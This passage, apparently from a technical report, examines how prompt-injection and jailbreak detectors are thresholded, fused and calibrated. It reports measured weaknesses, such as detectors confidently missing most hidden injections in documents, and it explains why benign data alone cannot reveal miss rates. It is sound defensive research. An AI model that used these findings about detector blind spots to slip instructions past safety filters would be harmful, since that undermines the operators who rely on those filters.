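| Unfamiliar tools, 3,000 new programs a day | 49% found, 47 false alarms a day | 98% found, 582 false alarms a day |

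Fusion limited the false alarms when the classifier went wrong, but it also missed many attacks. An operator who lets a classifier flag inputs on its own should watch how often it does so and be ready to turn that option off.

A developer can also apply regression only to the uncertain band, where the main detector's score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. Akinrele and Gowda tried this with a detector based on the meaning of the prompt. On HarmBench and Alpaca, re-scoring the band with a small learned model improved macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign prompts, from 0.717 to 0.736. But detection at an FPR of 1% fell from 18.7% to 2.2%, probably because the second model used its own scale and scored some benign prompts from the band above clear attacks. The developer can avoid this by rescaling the new scores to fit between the band's two limits, which keeps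 every prompt from the band below those that the main detector clearly flagged.

False alarms from the hard rules and the regression count toward the same limit. If the rules flag 0.2% of benign texts and the operator accepts 1% overall, the operator can set the threshold on the fused score to flag up to another 0.8%.

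## Weighting signals without labelled attacks

Logistic regression needs labelled attacks to fit its weights. An operator without them can still combine several detectors and stay within a false-alarm budget, because any set of weights can meet it. The weights only determine how many attacks the filter catches.

### Any fixed weights can meet the budget

After fixing the weights, an operator can compute the fused score of every text in a benign calibration set and set the threshold with the conformal or order-statistic rule. Both rules use only the ranks of the scores, so they work the same way for a weighted sum of ten detectors' scores as for a single detector's score.

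The next table uses three invented detectors whose scores on benign inputs are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack raises the first score by 3 and the second by 1, and does not change the third.

| Weights | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 1% | 80% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1% | 75% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1% | 49% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1% | 1% |

An operator with only benign texts sees the same 1% in every row, so they have no reason to prefer one. Equal weights do worse here than the first detector alone because the third detector adds only noise.

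The weights have to be final before calibration. An operator who tries 100 sets of weights and keeps the one that flags the fewest calibration texts has fitted the weights to those texts, and needs a fresh benign sample to set the threshold.

To choose between the rows, the operator needs information or assumptions about attacks from somewhere else.

| Basis for the weights | Data needed besides benign texts | Main assumption |
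|---|---|---|
| Combined p-values | None | All detectors are about equally useful |
| Agreement between detectors | Unlabelled traffic | Detectors make their errors independently |
| Positive–unlabelled learning | Unlabelled traffic | Harmless traffic still looks like the benign reference |
| Synthetic attacks | Attacks written for the purpose | Real attacks trigger the detectors in the same way |

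### Combining p-values

The simplest choice is to treat all detectors alike, using conformal p-values to put their scores on a common scale from 0 to 1. With p-values p₁ to pₘ, Bonferroni's rule flags a text when the smallest is at most α/m. Fisher's method adds up the evidence from all of them:

X = −2(ln p₁ + … + ln pₘ).

If the p-values of benign texts are independent and uniform, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. *CODiT* (2022), a paper on detecting unusual time series, gives the combined p-value in closed form. With t as the product of the m p-values, it is

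t × [1 + (−ln t) + (−ln t)²/2! + … + (−ln t)^(m−1)/(m−1)!].

Suppose three detectors each give a text a p-value of 0.05. Bonferroni's combined p-value is 3 × 0.05, or 0.15. For Fisher's method, the product of the p-values, t, is 0.000125 and −ln t is 8.99, which gives a combined p-value of 0.0063. With a budget of 1%, Fisher's method flags the text and Bonferroni's rule passes it.

According to *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022), Fisher's method is asymptotically optimal for independent tests, but detectors that read the same text are rarely independent. In the extreme case, the three detectors are copies of one another and always give the same p-value. Bonferroni's rule then flags only 0.33% of benign texts, about a third of the 1% budget. Fisher's method flags a text when X reaches 16.8, which happens when the shared p-value is 0.061 or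 lower, so it flags 6.1% of benign texts.

*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) merges 14 scores for unusual inputs using Fisher-style combinations, and adds a correction because p-values from the same input are often correlated. An operator with enough benign texts can instead use one benign sample to calculate p-values, compute X for every text in a second benign sample, and set the threshold from those X values. For the three copies, this raises the threshold from 16.8 to about 27.6 and returns the FPR to 1%.

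*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tested this repair on images, combining two statistics that clearly weren't independent. Tippett's rule, a relative of Bonferroni's that assumes independence, was much too conservative, but a threshold set on held-out ordinary images gave the intended FPR.

Some combinations are valid under any dependence without recalibration. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) studies these. The simplest is twice the arithmetic mean, which gives 0.10 in the example. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses averages of this kind to merge p-values computed from several layers of a language model. As with Bonferroni's rule, though, the filter may use much less than its budget.

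Recalibration corrects the FPR but does not change the weighting. Three copies of one detector still count three times and can outweigh a fourth detector that uses different evidence. Recalibration also does not settle the choice between Fisher and Bonferroni, which depends on how attacks affect the detectors.

Fisher's method also becomes unreliable when an operator combines p-values across texts, for instance to test whether a batch of prompts contains any attack, because p-values that share a calibration set are correlated. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* shows that with large samples and three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

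### Learning from agreement between detectors

Unlabelled traffic can show how often detectors agree, which carries some information about their accuracy. In 1979, Dawid and Skene used agreement to combine several annotators' answers without knowing the correct ones. In their model, as *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* (2026) summarises it, each annotator has a table of error rates, and an algorithm called expectation-maximisation estimates both these rates and the true labels. The algorithm guesses the labels, estimates the error rates from the guesses, revises the guesses, and repeats.

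Snorkel applies the same idea to rules and heuristics. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) describes how Snorkel learns from the agreements and disagreements among these sources to produce probabilistic labels for training a classifier. This approach is called weak supervision.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, found a shortcut that needs only three detectors and a square root. Let y be +1 for an attack and −1 for a benign text, and let vᵢ be detector i's vote on the same scale. Define aᵢ as the average of vᵢy, which is the share of correct votes minus the share of wrong ones. Define E₁₂ as the average of v₁v₂, which is the share of texts on which detectors 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree. An operator can compute E₁₂ without labels. Because y² is always 1,

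v₁v₂ = (v₁y)(v₂y).

If the detectors make their errors independently, the average of this product is the product of the averages. So E₁₂ = a₁a₂, and likewise E₁₃ = a₁a₃ and E₂₃ = a₂a₃. Multiplying E₁₂ by E₁₃ and dividing by E₂₃ leaves a₁², which gives

a₁ = √(E₁₂E₁₃/E₂₃).

Suppose E₁₂ is 0.56, E₁₃ is 0.48 and E₂₃ is 0.42. Then a₁ is √0.64, or 0.8, and dividing 0.56 and 0.48 by 0.8 gives 0.7 for a₂ and 0.6 for a₃. The detectors are right on 90%, 85% and 80% of texts. The root could also be negative, so the operator has to assume that the detectors do better than chance. If each is equally accurate on attacks and benign texts, its vote should count in proportion to the log-odds of its accuracy, which gives weights of 2.2, 1.7 and 1.4.

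### Why agreement misleads when attacks are rare

The shortcut gives each detector a single accuracy across all texts. When 1 text in 1,000 is an attack, benign texts carry 99.9% of the weight in that accuracy. The next table compares two invented detectors at that prevalence, assuming, generously, that the operator knows their accuracies exactly.

| | Cautious detector | Sensitive detector |
|---|---|---|
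| Detection rate | 5% | 90% |
| FPR | 0.1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Gain in log-odds from firing, judged by accuracy | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| Gain in log-odds from firing, by likelihood ratio | 4.0 | 6.8 |

Weights based on accuracy rank a text that only the cautious detector flags above a text that only the sensitive detector flags. With a false positive rate (FPR) budget of 1%, the filter can then use only the cautious detector's flags, because adding the sensitive detector's flags would raise the FPR to 1.1%, and it catches 5% of attacks. Ranking by likelihood ratio reverses the order, and the filter catches 90%.

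Dawid and Skene's model avoids this error because it estimates the detection rate and FPR separately. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) proves that a three-source method can also recover both, but only if the operator knows the prevalence and the errors are independent within each class. The method's error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many texts.

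Independence within each class is a strong assumption. Suppose 100,000 texts include 100 attacks, and two detectors each catch 90% of the attacks at an FPR of 1%. If their errors are independent, both flag about 81 of the attacks and only 10 benign texts. If a fifth of each detector's false alarms are the same texts, both flag about 200 benign texts. The model infers a group of texts that explains the joint flags, and in the second case most of that group is harmless, perhaps questions about computer security.

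Shared misses are worse, because two detectors that both pass an attack count as agreeing. Suppose detectors 1 and 2 in the earlier example share some of their errors, so that E₁₂ is 0.70 instead of 0.56, while their true accuracies stay at 90% and 85%. The formula now estimates their accuracies at 95% and 89%. It also lowers its estimate for the third detector, whose errors are independent, from 80% to 77%, so that detector gets less weight.

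Measurements on language-model judges suggest that such correlation is common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlation among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Choosing a different kind of judge may not help, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make decisions.

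More varied signals can do better. *SALUS* (2026) uses weak supervision to find wrong answers in collections of database queries, and its signals from different categories had an average correlation of only 0.081. A keyword list, a probe and a text classifier might also differ more than three classifiers trained on the same public attacks. But *SALUS* could check its results against 298 tasks with manually verified labels. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small trusted set to find shared errors, but an operator without labelled attacks can't build one that includes missed attacks.

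Without the independence assumption, votes only narrow down how accurate the judges could be. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every set of accuracies logically consistent with the judges' responses, including cases where their errors are correlated.

### Comparing live traffic with a benign reference

Positive–unlabelled learning uses labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. The labelled class is usually called positive, but for a filter it is the benign one. The operator trains a classifier on the detectors' scores to tell vetted benign texts from live traffic. If harmless traffic hasn't changed, only attacks can make the two differ. With prevalence π, the ratio of a text's frequency in live traffic to its frequency in the reference is

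(1 − π) + π × LR(x).

This rises with the likelihood ratio, so a perfect classifier would rank texts in the best possible order without seeing a single labelled attack.

*Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact in a method called AdaDetect. The method splits the benign reference inputs into two parts, mixes the second part with the live inputs, and trains a classifier to separate the first part from the mixture. It then compares each live input's score with the scores of the reference inputs in the mixture, and limits the average share of false alarms among the inputs it flags. This limit holds even if the classifier is poor, provided that harmless live inputs are exchangeable with the reference inputs.

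AdaDetect also needs many reference texts when attacks are rare. If an operator screens 1,000,000 texts, expects to flag at least 100 and accepts 10% false alarms among the flagged texts, the operator would need more than 100,000 reference texts in the mixture, by a rule that Marandon and colleagues cite.

Ordinary drift is a greater obstacle, because the classifier learns what is new in the traffic, and most of that is harmless. Suppose a pattern of scores is 90 times as common among attacks as among benign texts, and 0.1% of live texts are attacks. That pattern is only about 9% more common in live traffic than in the reference. If questions about invoices rise from 5.0% to 5.5% of traffic at the end of a quarter, they become 10% more common, and the classifier ranks them above the attacks.

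Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *VLMGuard*, report more encouraging results with unlabelled prompts that contain text and images. Their method finds the directions in which the guarded model's activations vary most, treats prompts whose activations lie far along those directions as probable attacks, and trains a classifier on the resulting labels. On one pair of benchmarks, the AUROC was 92.0% when 0.5% of the unlabelled prompts were malicious and 88.2% when 0.1% were, which amounted to a single malicious prompt. A classifier can hardly learn what attacks look like from one example, so the second result probably depends on how clearly the benchmark's malicious prompts stand out.

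Fang and colleagues also tested drift by adding 200 harmless exam questions to the training set and another 200 to the test set. By their measure, the exam questions differed more from the ordinary prompts than the malicious prompts did, but still received low scores. This shows that such a classifier need not score unfamiliar benign prompts as attacks. However, the method still needed some labels, because they used 100 labelled prompts to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cutoff for probable attacks.

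The reference traffic also has to be free of attacks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares windows of traffic with a benign reference to find people who query a model in bulk to copy it. When attackers' queries made up 1% of the reference, detection of windows with 5% attack traffic fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% or more of the reference, clean windows began to look anomalous.

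Even with a clean reference and no drift, the method can't recover the full prevalence. *DEDPUL* (2019) explains that the data determine only an upper limit on the labelled class's share of the mixture. If half the attacks produce scores distributed exactly like those of ordinary texts, the method counts them as benign and would estimate a true prevalence of 0.1% as 0.05% at most.

An operator with some old attacks on file can swap the roles of the classes and use attacks as the labelled class. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) show that learning is possible even if the labelled class has changed completely, provided that the other class stays fixed and there is unlabelled data from before and after the change. New attacks can therefore look entirely different from the old ones, as long as harmless traffic stays the same.

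A filter can also start from old labels and then label its own traffic. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled prompts and retrained it every week on its own decisions. Over ten months of prompts from 2023, weekly retraining cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. The jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's detector could recognise most of the next week's jailbreaks. About one prompt in six was a jailbreak, so the detector had far more attacks to learn from than it would on a service with a prevalence of 0.1%.

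Self-labelling failed on entirely new attacks because the detector labelled them benign. Piet and colleagues therefore added a behavioural test that separates a suspected jailbreak's wording from its request, attaches the wording to other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. At an FPR of 1%, this test missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while the retrained detector missed 0.2%, but it found some attacks that the detector had missed. After human review, attacks found this way could provide the labels that a regression needs.

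### Synthetic attacks as stand-in labels

An operator can also have a language model or a red team (people hired to attack the system) write attacks. A regression fitted to these attacks and to benign texts estimates how much more common each signal is in the attacks. Its weights are right for real attacks only if real attacks trigger the detectors at rates similar to those of the written ones.

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 injections, and 95% of them contain a phrase on the keyword list, which also matches 1% of benign texts. When a text has no match, the regression divides the odds of an attack by about 20. If only 30% of real attacks contain such a phrase, the correct divisor is about 1.4. With the fitted weights, the filter would let through attacks that the other detectors had correctly scored as suspicious. Akinrele and Gowda kept generated prompts out of their benchmark partly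 because such prompts may reflect researchers' assumptions about how people phrase attacks.

Synthetic data can still produce a useful filter. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained a small model to protect a search engine for financial reports at JPMorgan. They used 500 harmless queries from the search engine's logs and 500 generated attacks. One language model wrote the attacks and another tried to tell them from real queries. The second model's explanations were used to revise the prompt for the next round. The test set contained 467 harmless and 114 unsafe queries, all real.

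| Filter | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on the refined attacks | 0.92 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on attacks generated in one pass | 0.86 | 92% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.73 | 78% |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 0.45 | 80% |

In the training data, every synthetic text was an attack and every real one was harmless, so a model could separate them by recognising the generator's style. Lakara and colleagues refined the attacks to make this shortcut less reliable. The last row of the table matches the results of a filter that passes everything. The trained filters did much better on real queries, so they had learned more than the generator's style. Refining the attacks seems to have helped, although the gain in accuracy is only about 17 queries.

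*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) addresses the same shortcut more directly. Several generators write examples in pairs, one risky and one benign, with similar surface features, so style and vocabulary are weak predictors of the label. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's earlier safeguards, warns that poor examples of attacks may make a classifier worse. It recommends checking that each generated jailbreak draws harmful answers from a model trained only to be helpful.

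Random train-test splits don't show whether a filter has learned such shortcuts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 public datasets of attacks and benign prompts. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. For the 11 datasets that were entirely malicious or entirely benign, recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. One probe had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits, but only 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Reweighting the data and several other standard remedies didn't close the gap.

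The same test works for attack generators. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used four methods for extracting an application's hidden instructions, leaving each out of training in turn. Its detector, AdvGuard, caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the method left out and raised no false alarms. But the benign prompts for training and testing were split at random from the same collection, so a detector could have achieved the same result by learning to recognise that collection and flagging everything else.

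To test fused weights, an operator should therefore leave out one generator and one benign source together, fit the regression on the rest, and set the threshold on a separate benign sample from the service. Different prompts given to the same language model should count as one generator. The operator can then compare fitted and equal weights on the left-out generator at the same FPR. A regression on five signals fits only six numbers, so it is less likely to overfit to a generator's style than a classifier that reads the text, but the detector scores may themselves depend on that style. If the fitted weights do better only on the generators used to fit them, equal weights are the safer choice.

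## What benign data and confidence scores cannot show about missed attacks

An operator with nothing but benign texts can set a threshold, stay within a false-alarm budget and even combine several detectors, but can't work out how many attacks the filter will miss. The argument runs as follows:

1. A large benign sample shows how benign texts score.
2. Those scores and the threshold determine the FPR.
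3. The miss rate is the share of attacks that score below the threshold, so it depends only on how attacks score.
4. The benign texts would look the same whatever the attacks were, so they are compatible with any miss rate from 0% to 100%.

Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, meaning that more data of the same kind don't help to estimate it. With 30 million benign texts instead of 300, the operator would know the FPR far more precisely but still know nothing about the miss rate. Conformal guarantees don't help either, because they limit only the FPR.

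A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate that is computed from benign data alone must cover, on average, at least 95% of the range from 0% to 100%. The attacks could produce any miss rate in that range without changing the benign sample. To be right at least 95% of the time whatever the attacks are, the interval must therefore contain each possible rate, such as 0%, 40% or 100%, with a probability of at least 95%.

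Detection rates for real attacks vary nearly this much. *Beyond AUROC* tested the detector MTK with Llama 2 at a single threshold. MTK caught almost all AutoDAN jailbreaks but almost none of the requests translated into Zulu.

The argument doesn't imply that a filter probably misses most attacks. An operator who expects next month's attacks to score like last month's can estimate the miss rate from the old ones. But benign texts provide neither the old attacks' scores nor a reason to expect new attacks to score similarly.

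### A ceiling on detection

The total variation distance, which limits how much the FPR can change between environments, also limits detection. If δ is the distance between the distributions of attack scores and benign scores, the same reasoning gives

detection rate ≤ FPR + δ.

If δ is 0.3, a filter with an FPR of 1% catches at most 31% of attacks. If attacks score exactly like benign texts, δ is zero and the filter does no better than blocking at random. For the bell-curve detector from earlier examples, δ is 0.87, so at an FPR of 1% it can catch at most 88% of attacks, and it actually catches 75%.

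The inequality sets no useful minimum on the filter's performance. Suppose every attack scores 0.001 and no benign text does. Then δ is 1, its largest possible value, but a filter that blocks high scores catches nothing. An operator without example attacks can't calculate the maximum either, because δ depends on how attacks score.

### What a detector can learn from benign texts

The detector has been fixed so far, but an operator might instead train a new one on benign texts to flag anything unlike them. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, in which a learner sees samples from one distribution and must later flag inputs from another. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is possible. In the paper, the problem is learnable if, as the sample grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest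 that its class of classifiers allows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

If every pair of benign and attack distributions is allowed, no algorithm succeeds, because the two can overlap. Suppose 20% of benign texts and 20% of attacks come from the same pool, such as short requests to forward a file. If attacks are 1% of traffic, the best rule passes the pool and errs on 0.2% of traffic. If attacks are 99%, the best rule blocks the pool and again errs on 0.2%. An algorithm trained only on benign texts gets the same sample in both cases, so it chooses the same rule. Whether that rule passes or blocks the pool, it errs on 19.8% of traffic in one of the two cases.

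A false-alarm budget avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on prevalence. But the longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence either. Benign texts don't show which of two texts attackers will use more often, so they can't determine which one a detector should score higher.

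Fang and colleagues show that, even if no text is ever both benign and an attack, detectors built on standard neural networks can learn the task only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of up to 512 tokens meet this condition, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about 10^2560 of them. The guarantee describes what happens as the sample keeps growing, and no operator's sample will come near that number.

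Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the problem by allowing any classifier and letting the required sample size depend on the distributions. Assuming no overlap between familiar and novel inputs was still not enough to make detection learnable. It became learnable when they also assumed a minimum distance between the two, or a smooth enough density for either.

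If every attack lies at least a known minimum distance from all benign inputs, a filter can pass any input closer than that to a known benign example and flag everything else. It will catch every such attack, and its false alarms will fall as the sample of benign examples grows. For text, however, the attacker decides how far an attack lies from ordinary messages, so benign examples can't be used to confirm that attacks will keep the minimum distance. For example, an attacker who copies a routine request to pay an invoice and changes only the account number keeps almost no distance.

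Fang and colleagues show that, if there are finitely many possible benign distributions and the inputs are bounded, learning succeeds exactly when, for each benign distribution, a single classifier is close to the best one against every kind of novel input under consideration. The operator must therefore assume beforehand that some attacks will not occur.

### Attacks have to carry a payload

One objection is that an injection has to contain an instruction that the model will follow, and a jailbreak has to contain a harmful request. If ordinary text contains neither, attacks can't look entirely benign, and a filter should catch at least some of them.

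The objection concerns the text, but the threshold applies to the detector's score, which can be the same for two very different texts. The distance between the score distributions of attacks and benign texts is never larger than the distance between the distributions of the texts, and it can be zero even when no attack resembles any benign text. As an extreme example, a detector that scores texts only by length gives an attack the same score as any benign text of equal length.

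Biswas found a less extreme case in released detectors. He scored instructions that change how a model answers without asking for anything harmful, both alone and inside ordinary documents. Version 2 of Protect AI's classifier gave them an average score of 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside documents. Length didn't explain the drop, because the instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text but 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model, with 86 million parameters, scored them at 0.005 or less both alone and inside documents.

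Injections that detectors miss can still work. Biswas ran about 210 hidden injections through Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with no other defence, and 41% succeeded. The success rate was 38% for injections that Protect AI's classifier had missed and 46% for those it had caught. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, it was 44% for missed injections and 37% for caught ones. The error margins overlap in both comparisons, so there is no evidence that the detectors mainly missed attacks that would have failed anyway.

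The objection does give a reason to expect more from a detector that understands the text. When Biswas used Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, it had an AUROC of 0.91 on instructions that hijack the model's output, compared with 0.42 to 0.63 for the three classifiers he tested. Yet the judge missed 80.5% of these attacks at a threshold set on ordinary prompts. Its FPR on the benign documents was only 0.1%, so an operator with benign documents could have seen room to lower the threshold, but couldn't have told from them how many more attacks that would catch.

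### Counting misses with calibrated probabilities

Probability calibration seems to let an operator estimate the number of missed attacks without labelling any texts. If the scores are calibrated, the operator can add up the scores of the texts that pass. For example, a million passed texts with an average score of 0.00002 would contain about 20 attacks.

The scores would have to be extremely accurate, however. The usual measure of their accuracy is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts N scored texts into bins by score. If bin b has n_b texts, an average score of conf_b and a share acc_b of attacks, then

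ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |conf_b − acc_b|.

Suppose 900 texts have an average score of 0.02 and include 27 attacks, or 3%. Another 100 have an average score of 0.90 and include 70 attacks. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.029, which looks good. But the scores in the first group add up to 18 expected attacks, a third fewer than the 27 it contains.

The estimate gets worse as attacks get rarer. Its error can be as large as the number of passed texts times their ECE. With a million passed texts and an ECE of 0.01, the estimate could be off by 10,000 attacks, even if the service receives only 100. To estimate the misses to within 10, the ECE would have to be about 0.00001. To check that the ECE is that low, the operator would need a huge labelled sample of passed texts, including the missed attacks that the calculation was meant to save them from finding.

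Biswas states as a proposition that ECE can be low even when a detector gives the attacks it misses scores near 0. He defines the severity of the misses as the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's score, so severity is near 1 when those scores are near 0. Suppose the detector misses m attacks in a set of N texts and scores each at most e. The severity is then at least 1 − e, but the misses contribute at most m/N to the ECE.

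The bound on severity holds because each missed attack contributes at least 1 − e to the average. For the bound on ECE, suppose we relabel the missed attacks as benign. If k of them are in a bin with n texts, the bin's share of attacks changes by k/n. The bin's weight is n/N, so its contribution to the ECE changes by at most k/N. The ECE therefore changes by at most m/N over all bins.

If a filter misses all 100 attacks among 1,000,000 prompts and gives each attack a score of 0.001, the severity is 0.999 and the misses add at most 0.0001 to the expected calibration error (ECE). Missing every attack affects the ECE less as attacks become rarer.

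Perfect calibration doesn't ensure detection either. If 1 in 1,000 texts is an attack, a detector that scores every text at 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish attacks from benign texts.

### Confident misses in tests

Biswas measured these effects on Protect AI's classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, keeping the 1% thresholds from standalone prompts for all five test sets. One set contained standalone injections and another contained jailbreaks. Two contained documents with hidden instructions, which either inserted scams and misinformation or changed the form of the output, for example by making the model answer in emoji. The fifth, NotInject, contained no attacks, so the table gives miss rates only for the other four.

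| Detector | Standalone injections | Harmful content in documents | Hijacks in documents | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 13.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 1.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 8.3% |

Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but the average severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses. A low score on a passed text therefore did not indicate that the detector worked well on that kind of text.

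Much of the severity result follows from the thresholds, as Biswas acknowledges. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so its severity must be above 1 minus the threshold. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so severity had to be above 0.996. He also reports that the average score of the missed attacks was 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold, so they weren't close to it.

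The larger Prompt Guard 2 also shows that a detector can have a low ECE overall and still be badly calibrated on attacks. Its ECE was 0.062 on the 838 documents with harmful content, but its calibration error was 0.907 on the 60 that were attacks. Because so few of the documents were attacks, a detector that scored every one of the 838 at zero would have had an ECE of about 0.072, only slightly worse.

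The error on attacks alone is essentially the average distance of their scores from 1, so the perfectly calibrated detector that scores everything at 0.001 would get 0.999. This error also doesn't predict the miss rate. Prompt Guard 2 had an error of 0.907 on attacks but still caught 78.3% of them, because its threshold was so low. It also flagged 14.5% of the benign documents.

An operator who noticed those false alarms would recalibrate on benign documents. Biswas tried this with a 1% budget:

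| Detector | Test set | FPR before | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | Harmful content | 39.7% | 65.0% | 98.3% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | Hijacks | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Harmful content | 14.5% | 21.7% | 68.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Hijacks | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |

Recalibration lowered the FPR to about 1%, a success if measured only on benign texts. It also made the filter nearly useless in three of the four combinations of detector and attack in the table, but the results on benign texts did not show this.

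The hijack results may overstate the detectors' faults. All the document attacks came from one benchmark, BIPIA, and Biswas always put the instruction at the end. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect explicit overrides, and a request for a translation isn't necessarily one. But an operator who assumed the detector covered such attacks would not have learned otherwise from benign texts or low scores.

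### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling makes overconfident scores less extreme. If z is the log-odds of a detector's original score, the new score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)),

where the temperature T is a positive constant. A developer chooses T on labelled texts, usually to make the labels as probable as possible. With T = 4, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.76 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.24.

Because T is positive, the ranking of texts stays the same, so the detection rate at an FPR of 1% does too. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 don't change either, because a log-odds of zero stays at zero.

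Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested how well scaling corrects the probabilities themselves. They used 12 public benchmarks to study nine language models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and calculated ECE from each model's confidence in its own verdict. For prompts, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for the best model, WildGuard, to 28.5% for Llama Guard, and several models gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%.

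A model can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. On prompts from jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each prompt falls, so it can be high even when the model's probabilities are badly distorted.

Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the others, as an operator would apply a temperature fitted on old attacks to new ones. Llama Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and WildGuard's from 14.4% to 14.0%. Llama Guard's ECE on harmful requests from HarmBench was still 66.7%.

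They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It estimates a model's bias from its scores on an input without content, such as a single space, and corrects its other scores for that bias. This lowered the average ECE of five of the six models that classify prompts by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. An operator without labelled attacks could not have known whether it would lower or raise a model's ECE.

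*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger eBay test on prompt injections, using 47,611 inputs kept separate from the data for choosing prompts, temperatures and thresholds. The test compared both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 with GPT-5.5 as a judge and with Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to give calibrated probabilities for automated decisions.

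| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR | Miss rate at 0.5 | FPR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.897 | 8.4% | 17.1% | 13.0% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 64.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 1.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 0.9% | 90.8% | 14.3% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught no more attacks than random blocking would have. The judge ranked attacks best overall, but Jev caught more at the strict threshold.

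Temperature scaling cut the larger Prompt Guard 2's ECE from 0.821 to 0.571, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model still missed 39,119 of 41,981 attacks, the same number as before. Scaling only made the misses look less certain, raising their average score from 0.011 to 0.287. The original average of 0.011 also supports Biswas's finding that misses are confident, since missed attacks could have scored anywhere below 0.5. For the judge, scaling raised the ECE from 0.221 to 0.269, even though Lan and colleagues had fitted its temperature on separate labelled data.

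Training for calibration gave Jev no consistent advantage. Its ECE was 0.541, slightly better than the scaled Prompt Guard 2's, but it did worse on log loss, which heavily penalises confident errors. These figures apply to an unusual mixture in which 88.2% of inputs were attacks, most of them from BIPIA, and calibration error changes with the mixture. The detection rates depend on which attacks the mixture contains, but not on the overall share of attacks.

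### Deferring uncertain texts to a reviewer

A filter could also escalate texts with uncertain scores, but this catches missed attacks only if their scores are uncertain. A filter that escalates everything between 0.1 and 0.9 will still pass an attack that scores 0.01. Biswas predicted for this reason that escalation would help least where operators need it most, but didn't test the prediction.

Lan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the reviewer and escalated a growing share of inputs to it, starting with the most uncertain, until the whole system missed at most 1% of attacks.

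| First detector | Inputs escalated | Miss rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 91.9% | 1.0% | 40.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 92.5% | 1.0% | 43.7% |
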